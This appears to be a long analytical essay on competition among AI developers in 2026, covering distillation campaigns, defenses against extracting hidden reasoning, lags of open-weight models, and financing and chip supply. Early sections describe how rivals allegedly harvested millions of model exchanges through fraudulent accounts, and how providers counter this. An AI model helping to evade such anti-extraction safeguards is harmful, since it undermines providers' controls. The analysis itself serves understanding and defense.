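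The reasoning in a model's answers is the part most valuable to a rival. Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The first solved 80.4% and the second 71.8% (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the news site Wallstreetcn), so the model trained on summaries failed on 44% more of the problems.

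It is less clear that hiding the reasoning gives lasting protection. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a rival would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. They found that this further training can defeat some defenses, and that data easily obtained from commercial models can improve reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning does. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI ran a similar comparison with a light round of reinforcement learning at the end, and the models trained on exact reasoning still performed better. The two results are compatible if heavier reinforcement learning removes that advantage. In that case, a rival would need more compute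 to catch up when the reasoning is hidden, but one with compute to spare could still do it.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The numbers in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), were much larger. That report covers seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five of them. The last column converts each count to a daily average because the periods differ.

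| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic alleges that some of these companies also used Claude as a research assistant. It says Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments, and Zhipu used it to grade the output of other models. A follower can therefore gain from a leader's model without imitating its answers.

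These counts of competitors' behavior come only from Anthropic, which cites them in support of restrictions on chip sales to China. But others have made similar accusations. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, including five that Anthropic had named. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

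None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba had not answered questions from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory by calling the allegations groundless, describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatening countermeasures if the United States acted on the allegations (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the technique is common. Anthropic also calls it legitimate, but objects to secret, large-scale use without permission.

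EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation. In 2023, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, 2026), which suggests its managers thought distillation was valuable. But Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain it, and also credits Chinese talent and investment.

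Developers have since made copying harder. Anthropic now summarizes Claude's reasoning, blocks suspicious requests and asks some customers to prove their identity. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, O’Shei reports.

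The difference between 90% and 99% could matter a great deal. Epoch AI puts the data needed to distill DeepSeek-R1 at around 4 billion tokens, and thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A cut of 90% would leave a company in MiniMax's position with 10 billion tokens, still more than enough by that standard. A cut of 99% would leave 1 billion. (This is only a rough guide, since a broader set of skills would need more data and summaries are worth less than full reasoning.)

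Blocking distillers also reduces the revenue the leader can reinvest, because distillers pay for what they use. According to 许, Anthropic said publicly that it had given up meaningful revenue, covering trillions of tokens. Honest customers also lose out when a developer hides its model's reasoning. O’Shei objects that businesses need to see that reasoning to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

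A single developer can't protect the whole frontier in this way. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model for one campaign after running into stronger safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. If two developers have nearly equal models and only one defends its own well, a follower loses little by copying the other's.

### Repeating what somebody else has shown to work

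A developer that keeps its methods secret still reveals that they work. Suppose ten research directions look equally promising, each costs $100 million to try, and only one succeeds. A pioneer that tries them in random order spends $550 million on average to find the one that works. A follower that knows which one succeeded still has to work out the details, but it spends only $100 million because it doesn't have to try the others.

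OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, and several other developers also followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. Its figure for o1, which it calls a speculative guess, is ten times higher. In an earlier case, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, working from limited public information.

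DeepSeek succeeded partly because its researchers had developed efficient methods of their own, including a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. They may also have trained their models on output from OpenAI's, a практice known as distillation. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024, and that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. No public evidence shows how much each contributed to DeepSeek's success.

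Timing also helped. When a method is new, even its inventor has spent little on it, so a follower can match the early results cheaply. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were closest to the frontier around the release of R1. R1 therefore shows how fast a rival can copy a new idea at the most favorable time, while the idea is still cheap to use.

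### Papers and open weights

A published paper explains a method but seldom includes the training data or the many small settings and failed attempts behind the result. An open-weight release gives rivals more, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters, use all of its abilities at once and modify it. But rivals don't necessarily learn how to train its successor, since the developer may keep its data and code private.

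*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. By March 2026 other developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Luong argues that this shared work helps Chinese companies stay near the frontier with limited compute. A company in a group that publishes its weights can start from the best model any member has published.

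The leader can use the same open models and published papers as its rivals, and it has more compute to exploit them. Epoch AI therefore doubts that shared methods favor followers very much. If a published technique makes everyone's chips 20% more productive, a developer with ten times a rival's compute still has a tenfold advantage. Open weights help a follower catch up when they spare it work the leader has already done, but they usually don't include the leader's own secrets. Companies can also stop publishing. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but had moved toward closed ones by early 2026, while promising to release open versions eventually.

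### Staff who leave and files that thieves take

A researcher who changes employer brings knowledge that rivals can't get from any model's answers, such as which experiments failed and which results are reliable. The new employer does not get the old one's chips or data, and may lack the compute to repeat the researcher's earlier work.

Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, but the largest developers also hire from smaller companies and universities. Epoch AI found that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

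Staff moves probably help American rivals keep up with each other more than they help Chinese ones. American companies can match each other's pay and have enough compute to use what a new hire knows. The knowledge spread this way is also much harder to measure than distillation, because nobody can count the ideas a person takes to a new employer.

Theft could give a rival more than any other route, because someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, including the knowledge that distillation loses. Mahmood lists traditional espionage and theft among the ways China could acquire American AI, in written testimony to a US House committee. Successful thefts are hard to count because the victim may never find out.

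If the leader releases a better model every four months, even a rival that steals the complete model matches the leader for four months at most, then has to steal again or train a successor. Stolen research code and experiment records might be worth more in the long run, because they also help with the next model. The thief needs chips both to run a stolen model for many users and to build on stolen research.

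### Why followers still need compute

Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models, so even companies that copy a good deal have to find out for themselves what works. If copying removed the need for research, a follower could spend nearly all its compute on a single large training run.

Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning either. A model that must handle long tasks in many settings needs practice in those settings, and its developer has to build them and pay for the attempts. Anthropic adds that collecting and using answers on a large scale requires advanced chips. This claim supports its case for export controls, but any follower does need compute to train on 100 billion tokens, wherever the tokens come from.

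Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. If distillation makes the follower's compute three times as effective, the follower can match what the leader could do with 30 units, and the effective gap falls from tenfold to about threefold. Distillation stops helping once the follower tries to overtake the leader, because there is no stronger model left to copy.

### How far behind the followers are

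Epoch AI measures the lag of open-weight models by finding how long ago closed models reached the same score. In October 2025 it put the lag at about three months on its Capabilities Index. For January to May 2026 it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than before.

More specialized tests have mostly found longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for a cybersecurity index and a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Britain's AI security institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a lag of 3.4 months for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial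 Analysis.

| Published | Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| August 2026 | British institute, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

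Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Because this average covers several years, it is consistent with a shorter lag in 2026.

It is hard to tell from these figures whether the gap is growing. The two readings from the Capabilities Index differ by only a month. The British institute found that open models were catching up in cybersecurity, while Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has suggested that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model at the time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

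Moonshot's choice of benchmarks is one reason for caution. Developers can also train toward well-known tests, and distillation makes this easier because a company can collect answers to the kind of question a test contains. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This is the best evidence that public benchmark scores understate how far followers lag, perhaps by a factor of two.

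A lag measured this way also reflects only past progress. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 did, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The lag doesn't show how long open models would need to reach 60. Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month, the follower gains 1.5, and the follower is 8 points behind. The leader passed the follower's present score four months ago, but the follower will need more than five months to reach the leader's present score. Models that a leader keeps for internal use would add to the gap.

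None of these figures measures one developer's lead over its closest rival. Anthropic and OpenAI are level at the top, so a developer trying to get ahead of all its rivals would have to outpace one with comparable compute and staff, which is harder than staying ahead of companies with a tenth of its budget.

### Whether the lag shrinks when progress speeds up

Faster progress increases the leader's advantage only if copying doesn't speed up as much, as Kokotajlo recognized when he corrected his argument. Some parts of copying are already very fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Working out how to reproduce a method takes longer, though AI that speeds up the leader's research could speed this up too. Training may be the slowest step. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a large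 training run, and a follower short of chips can't easily shorten it. The leader also has to train its models, but with ten times the compute it can finish a run of the same size much sooner or do several at once.

A follower with plenty of compute could therefore plausibly shorten its lag as progress speeds up, while one with little compute probably couldn't. The most useful evidence would be a series of lags measured on private tests, together with the speed of the frontier over the same months. If the frontier came to move twice as fast, a fall in the lag from four months to two would mean that followers were keeping up, while a steady four-month lag would mean that the leader was pulling away in capability. The rise from three months to four between late 2025 and early 2026 slightly favors the leader, but a single strong release like Kimi K3 could reverse it.

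## Who pays for compute: retained earnings and outside investors

Copying lets a follower get more out of each chip, but it still has to pay for its chips. If outside investors will fund them, the leader's larger income gives it little advantage. Otherwise, each developer can buy only what its own sales support, and reinvestment favors whoever earns more.

### When past profit makes no difference

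In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, under ideal conditions, a company's value does not depend on how it pays for its investments. These conditions include no taxes, no bankruptcy costs, and investors who know as much as managers do.

Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and will earn $30 billion. A leader with savings pays the $10 billion itself, and its owners gain $20 billion. A follower with no savings, and nothing else of value, has to sell shares. If investors know the model will earn $30 billion, they will accept a third of the company for their $10 billion. The original owners keep the other two thirds, worth $20 billion, so they gain as much as the leader's owners.

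Real investors have to guess how much the follower's model will earn. If they guess only $15 billion, they will want two thirds of the company for the same money, which leaves the original owners with $10 billion instead of $20 billion. If they guess $8 billion, they won't invest at all, while the leader can go ahead whatever outsiders believe.

Investors also know that managers are most eager to sell shares when the price is too high, and may treat the sale itself as a warning. Reported figures don't always reassure them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

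A developer can borrow without giving up shares, but a lender gets no part of a huge success and so cares mostly about failure. If a lender can earn 4% safely and a developer has a 10% chance of repaying nothing, the lender must charge 15.6% to earn the same return on average. If it could recover half of the loan by selling the developer's chips, 10% would be enough. If a rich company promised to cover the loss, the rate could fall almost to 4%. A young developer therefore borrows much more cheaply when it can offer hardware as security or find a strong guarantor.

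Investors can also widen a lead. In the example below, the leader can spend $20 billion of its own income on compute and the follower $16 billion. Investors then add $36 billion.

| How investors divide the money | Leader's compute budget | Follower's compute budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside money | $20 billion | $16 billion | 1.25 |
| Equally | $38 billion | $34 billion | 1.12 |
| In proportion to income | $40 billion | $32 billion | 1.25 |
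| Three quarters to the leader | $47 billion | $25 billion | 1.88 |

Investors who can't judge a developer's research will judge the developer by its latest model and sales, so a small lead in either can attract a large share of the money. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, the same month its revenue run rate passed $47 billion (Anthropic, 2026). But investors who rely on the latest model can change their minds when the next one comes out, and then fund a different company.

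### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic began its largest expansion well before it could afford it. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American data centers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind this plan. The companies involved arranged much of that debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

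About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A separate company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on most of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

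| Part of the chip debt | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom cover losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The 2.75-point difference between A2 and B comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise is worth less than that to the borrower, because the A2 lenders also have the right to be repaid before the B lenders, which would lower their rate even without the promise.

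The remaining $15.2 billion pays for buildings at five sites. Developers own the buildings and rent them to Fluidstack, which provides the space to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, lenders still charge 7.75%, and Epoch AI suggests that they worry about construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for frontier developers. Anthropic's case supports this well. It had less revenue and less compute than OpenAI when it made these plans, and outside investors paid for it to catch up. This also counts against the idea that a leader's earnings shut out its rivals.

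However, lenders took direct risk on Anthropic for only the $4.5 billion in part B, about 9% of the total. For nearly all the rest, they relied partly on Broadcom or Google, which both profit when anyone installs more TPUs. A follower can borrow on this scale if a rich supplier wants it as a customer, but might get much worse terms without one. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by the end of 2028 for several developers, including OpenAI.

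### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier. It also reported a net loss of $104 billion, of which about $94 billion was an accounting adjustment, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that holders could exchange for shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though it uses no cash. Sacra reports that the operating loss, which excludes this adjustment, was $1.26 billion.

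Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of the year, far more than the $482 million it spent on equipment and other long-lived assets. As recently as the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, but two quarters later it earned $2.08.

Anthropic had spent little of its investors' money by then. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that it had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still held $131 billion. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time, issuing about 956 million new shares at $83 each on the terms that Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18. The banks handling the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million, as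 Anthropic (2026) reported two days later. Together these sales raised $91.6 billion before fees, and a planned $26 billion private share sale would bring the total to about $118 billion.

The purchase commitments and leases in Anthropic's amended filing of November 10 are larger still, totaling $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule.

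| Period | Amount |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion |
| Total | $900.9 billion |

The first year's $70.7 billion is 87% of the $81 billion run rate that Anthropic reported for the end of October, whereas compute took 58% of revenue in the third quarter. To bring the share back to 58%, Anthropic would need revenue of about $122 billion over those twelve months. After that, the commitments average $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. (The comparison is a little harsh, because some of the money may buy equipment that lasts for several years.)

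Not all of these payments are certain. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the slightly lower total in the previous version of the filing came from agreements that could still be canceled or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing. Very little of that is due in the first year. The total excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

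Customers have promised far less in return, about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat nine times out of ten. This makes sense if Anthropic forecasts well, but it has little history to learn from, and its revenue has grown too erratically for anyone to know where the 10th percentile lies.

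### How much of the bill each developer covers

One way to compare developers is by the percentage of their compute bill they could pay from revenue after covering all other costs. At 100%, a developer could pay for all its current compute without outside money. The estimates below don't count the stock that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their staff in 2026 as a cost, because it required no cash at the time.

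| Developer | Period | Share of compute covered by own income |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | about 24% |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | about 126% |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | 13% to 35% |
| Google, all businesses | 2025 | about 180% |
| Meta, all businesses | 2025 | about 160% |

Anthropic's figure for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's spending estimates, which are based on press reports. In the third quarter of 2026, compute cost the company about $9.8 billion, and it had $2.5 billion, or 15% of its revenue, left after paying for it. This $2.5 billion excludes the $2.0 billion donation charge and the cost of shares for staff. With all costs counted, Anthropic's own income covered about 94% of its compute.

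OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, up nearly 50% from the quarter before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $20.9 billion. The table's range assumes that compute made up 60% to 80% of that spending, because OpenAI has not published the figure. If the true share were 52% or less, OpenAI's other costs would have used up all its revenue, leaving none to pay for compute.

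The adjusted loss leaves out another $2.6 billion in shares for staff, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Including these shares, revenue covered 43% of OpenAI's total costs. In 2025, revenue of $13.07 billion covered 38% of the company's $34 billion in costs, according to audited accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and summarized in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. So OpenAI has made some progress toward covering its costs with revenue, but much less than Anthropic.

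Google and Meta can pay for compute with money from advertising and other established businesses. According to their annual accounts, Google's parent company Alphabet earned about $165 billion in cash from its operations in 2025 and spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment, while Meta earned about $116 billion and spent about $72 billion. These figures are not directly comparable with those for other AI developers, since both companies own much of their hardware and use it for far more than AI models. But they show that neither company had to fund its AI work from AI revenue alone.

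Even so, Google and Meta both looked for outside money in 2026. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Meta sought up to $95 billion from a share offering, Radar Digital reports. They want the money to expand faster, whereas OpenAI needs outside funding just to continue at its present size.

The table understates Anthropic's reliance on outside capital. A developer that rents its hardware pays for it gradually, but someone else must pay the full price up front. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's surplus would take almost four years to reach that amount. Anthropic can pay its rent from its earnings, but it still depends on other companies' ability to borrow. It will also need more cash up front if it goes ahead with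 its plan to buy chips and equip some data centers itself.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors and the companies it does the most business with, according to PitchBook (2026), which tracks private investment. Anthropic has agreed to buy at least $121.3 billion of services from Google and $110 billion from Amazon. People call such arrangements circular because part of the money a supplier invests comes back to it as sales.

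A supplier may be willing to pay more for a developer's shares than other investors would. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares, and the developer spends the money on cloud capacity that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. If that capacity would otherwise have sat unused, the cloud company has in effect paid $6 billion for $10 billion of shares. There is no discount if other customers would have bought the capacity for $10 billion. Circular deals should therefore help followers most when suppliers have spare capacity.

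Suppliers also have a reason to keep several developers in business, since a single dominant developer could demand lower prices. As a shareholder and supplier, Google gains from Anthropic's success, but it also loses some customers to Anthropic's competing models.

The danger in a circular deal is that sales between the two companies can grow without enough demand from anyone else. OpenAI's 2025 accounts give some reason for concern. It paid close to half of its $34 billion in costs to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and a major shareholder. Those payments exceeded OpenAI's entire revenue, so money from customers alone could not have covered them.

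The concern applies less to Anthropic in 2026. Its compute cost more than $15 billion in the second and third quarters combined, yet it still held nearly all the money investors had ever given it. Most of what it pays Google and Amazon must therefore come from customers. But some of those customers may also depend on investors, and the five largest accounted for about 25% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra.

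In December 2025 the Bank of England warned about growing links between AI companies and credit markets. When a company's lenders, suppliers and shareholders overlap, trouble at one can spread more easily to the others.

A developer's funding and its rivals' funding can therefore fail together. If Anthropic stopped paying its rent, Google could lose a customer, some of the value of its shares and the money it had promised to Fluidstack's lenders, all at once.

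### If outside money stops

Suppose that from the end of November 2026 no AI company could sell shares or borrow. Existing contracts would remain in force, and each developer would have to cover its spending from its income and savings.

Anthropic could meet its compute commitments through the end of 2030 even if its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year. Its costs other than compute are about $18 billion a year, excluding donations and shares for staff, which would leave about $63 billion a year for compute. By the end of 2030 that would add up to $266 billion, $185 billion less than its commitments for the period. It has about $264 billion to cover this gap, counting the credit line and the proceeds of the share sale. On these assumptions, it could still meet its commitments if its revenue fell by nearly a quarter, to $62 billion a year.

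The result depends heavily on the payments outside the official total. If $150 billion of those also fell due by the end of 2030, Anthropic would need revenue of about $98 billion a year. That is only a fifth more than its annualized revenue in October, but it would have to find the extra customers during what would probably be a bad time for the whole industry. It also could not simply cancel its orders. According to Tully, it must pay for 70% of its main infrastructure contracts, by value, whether or not it uses the capacity.

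A funding stop would also affect Anthropic through its suppliers. Some of them have to borrow before they can buy chips or build, and Anthropic has warned investors that their capacity could arrive late or not at all. Anthropic would then owe less, but it would also have less compute than it planned. Even if it had the money for a new data center, it might not find a supplier able to build one.

OpenAI would have to change course much sooner. Investors committed $122 billion to it in March 2026, and its adjusted losses over the next two quarters totaled $21 billion. If those losses roughly match the cash it used, and if all the committed money arrives, the remaining $101 billion would cover losses at the third-quarter rate until about the end of 2028. This estimate is rough because, as 金融界 points out, a company's operating loss is not the same as the cash it spends.

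OpenAI told investors in April that it expected its capacity to grow several times over within a year or so. If it tried to do that without outside investors, its savings would run out much sooner than at its present size. To break even on its third-quarter revenue, it would have to cut its spending by about half. The easiest large item to cut is research compute, since customers would keep paying for existing models. OpenAI could survive this way, but it would fall behind in developing new models.

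Google and Meta would lose the least. At 2025 levels, each could pay for all its buildings and equipment with cash from its own operations and have tens of billions of dollars left over. They would still have to slow any expansion that relied on selling shares or bonds, and Google would bear some of its customers' losses. Smaller developers without profitable parent companies would probably suffer most.

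The timing of the shock would matter as much as its size. If funding had stopped in November 2025, Anthropic's income would have covered only about a quarter of its compute, and the expansion that later helped it serve its customers would have been very hard to build. A year later, it had enough earnings and savings to carry on. Large earnings give a developer little advantage while outside funding is plentiful, but they could determine which developer stays at the frontier when that funding runs out.

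### Whether Anthropic's listing leaves OpenAI behind

Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that Anthropic's share sale has left OpenAI unable to keep up, so only Anthropic and Google are still serious contenders. Anthropic can now sell more shares on the stock market whenever it needs money. Investors can also compare OpenAI with Anthropic, and OpenAI has less revenue and an operating loss 24 times as large. Pejic expects that OpenAI could list only at a valuation well below the $1.25 trillion it has sought privately. He calls this a "down-round trap", after the term for selling shares at a lower price than in the previous funding round.

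OpenAI's losses are a serious weakness, but the ratio of 24 exaggerates it. Anthropic's operating loss was so close to zero that almost any loss would look enormous in comparison, and the ratio would have been meaningless a quarter earlier, when Anthropic made a profit. OpenAI covered 43% of its costs and Anthropic covered 97%, which is a fairer comparison but still very unfavorable to OpenAI.

The listing adds less than Pejic suggests. OpenAI's private funding round in March was worth $122 billion, slightly more than Anthropic raised from its listing and private sale together. The Straits Times reports that by November OpenAI was raising money at the $1.25 trillion valuation, compared with $852 billion in March. If that round went through, OpenAI's valuation would have risen almost 50% in less than a year. If it did not, a later listing at $1 trillion would miss the target but would not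 be a down round, because it would still be above the March valuation.

A lower valuation makes raising money more expensive but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If each company wanted to raise another $50 billion, Anthropic would have to give new investors about 2.5% of the company, based on a valuation of about $2 trillion at $110 a share, the price it passed on December 1. OpenAI would have to give up 3.8% at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 7.4% if its valuation halved. OpenAI's owners would dislike that, but a company that believes it is competing for an enormous prize would surely accept it. OpenAI would be unable to raise the money only if investors refused to buy at any price it could accept, for example because they expected its losses never to end.

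Recent sales could support either view. OpenAI grew about as fast as Anthropic in the third quarter, with new models and large price cuts. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Fortune reported in December that the figure was roughly the same two months later, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If OpenAI's revenue has stalled while its costs keep rising, its next funding round will be much harder than the last, whether or not Anthropic's shares are publicly traded.

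Anthropic has a real advantage in late 2026, but two weeks of trading cannot show that it will last. Its share price fell to about $82 before recovering, so the market can also make its funding more expensive. Anthropic's history is the best evidence that its rivals' disadvantage need not be permanent, because a year earlier it was the smaller company with large losses, and investors funded its growth.

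### Signs that earnings decide the ranking

So far, outside money has often come before earnings. Investors and suppliers backed Anthropic's data centers before its revenue rose sharply, and they have paid for most of OpenAI's compute throughout. If earnings were replacing outside money as the main source of funding, developers would order large amounts of compute only after their income had risen, and they could no longer raise tens of billions of dollars with a good demonstration but no sales.

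Anthropic and OpenAI make a useful comparison because their best models are about equally capable but their earnings are very different. If Anthropic's compute capacity grows faster than OpenAI's through 2027 and 2028, that would be evidence of an advantage from reinvested earnings only if the extra money came from Anthropic's operations rather than from investors. It would also help to know whether OpenAI tried to raise as much and failed.

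Interest rates will show earlier whether past earnings matter. Anthropic's lenders charged 8.5% on the part of the chip debt that Broadcom did not guarantee, before they had seen most of Anthropic's growth. If Anthropic can soon borrow at 6% without a guarantor while a developer with equally good models but large losses has to pay 12%, lenders will have made cheap compute depend on past earnings. If both pay about the same, earnings matter much less than the leader's supporters believe.

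The clearest test would be a year in which outside funding became scarce for every developer. Those that covered their own costs would keep buying compute while the others cut back, and the ranking by compute capacity would come to match the ranking by earnings. If a developer with heavy losses kept pace because a supplier or a government paid its bills, the ranking by capacity would still depend on who was willing to fund it.

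## Who gets the chips when compute is scarce

A developer with plenty of money can still run short of compute if suppliers can't make enough chips or won't sell or rent them to it. In August 2026 Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, told investors that its sales could double in the following year if its suppliers could keep up, but it expected growth of only about 70%. Analysts put its revenue for the current year at about $411 billion (Martin 2026, *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*), so customers wanted over $120 billion more equipment than Nvidia expected to deliver. When the shortage is that large, suppliers can influence which developers grow.

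### From the factory to the data center

Nvidia designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, including those of Nvidia and its main competitors. In a step called packaging, TSMC or a specialist firm then joins each processor to stacks of fast memory. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, supply nearly all of that memory. Finally, a cloud company or a developer installs the finished chips in a data center with enough power to run them.

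Memory was Nvidia's biggest constraint in August. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said prices had already risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. Some buyers of complete systems were waiting up to a year. A developer can't get around this shortage by switching to another chip designer, because the others need the same kind of memory.

Nvidia has reserved production capacity through 2028 by committing billions of dollars to six suppliers of packaging, testing and other parts, as Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. Its supply commitments rose by nearly $250 billion in a single quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. Suppliers can use this money to expand, so the deals increase total supply as well as Nvidia's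 share of it. But a smaller designer that can't pay years ahead may find the new capacity already taken.

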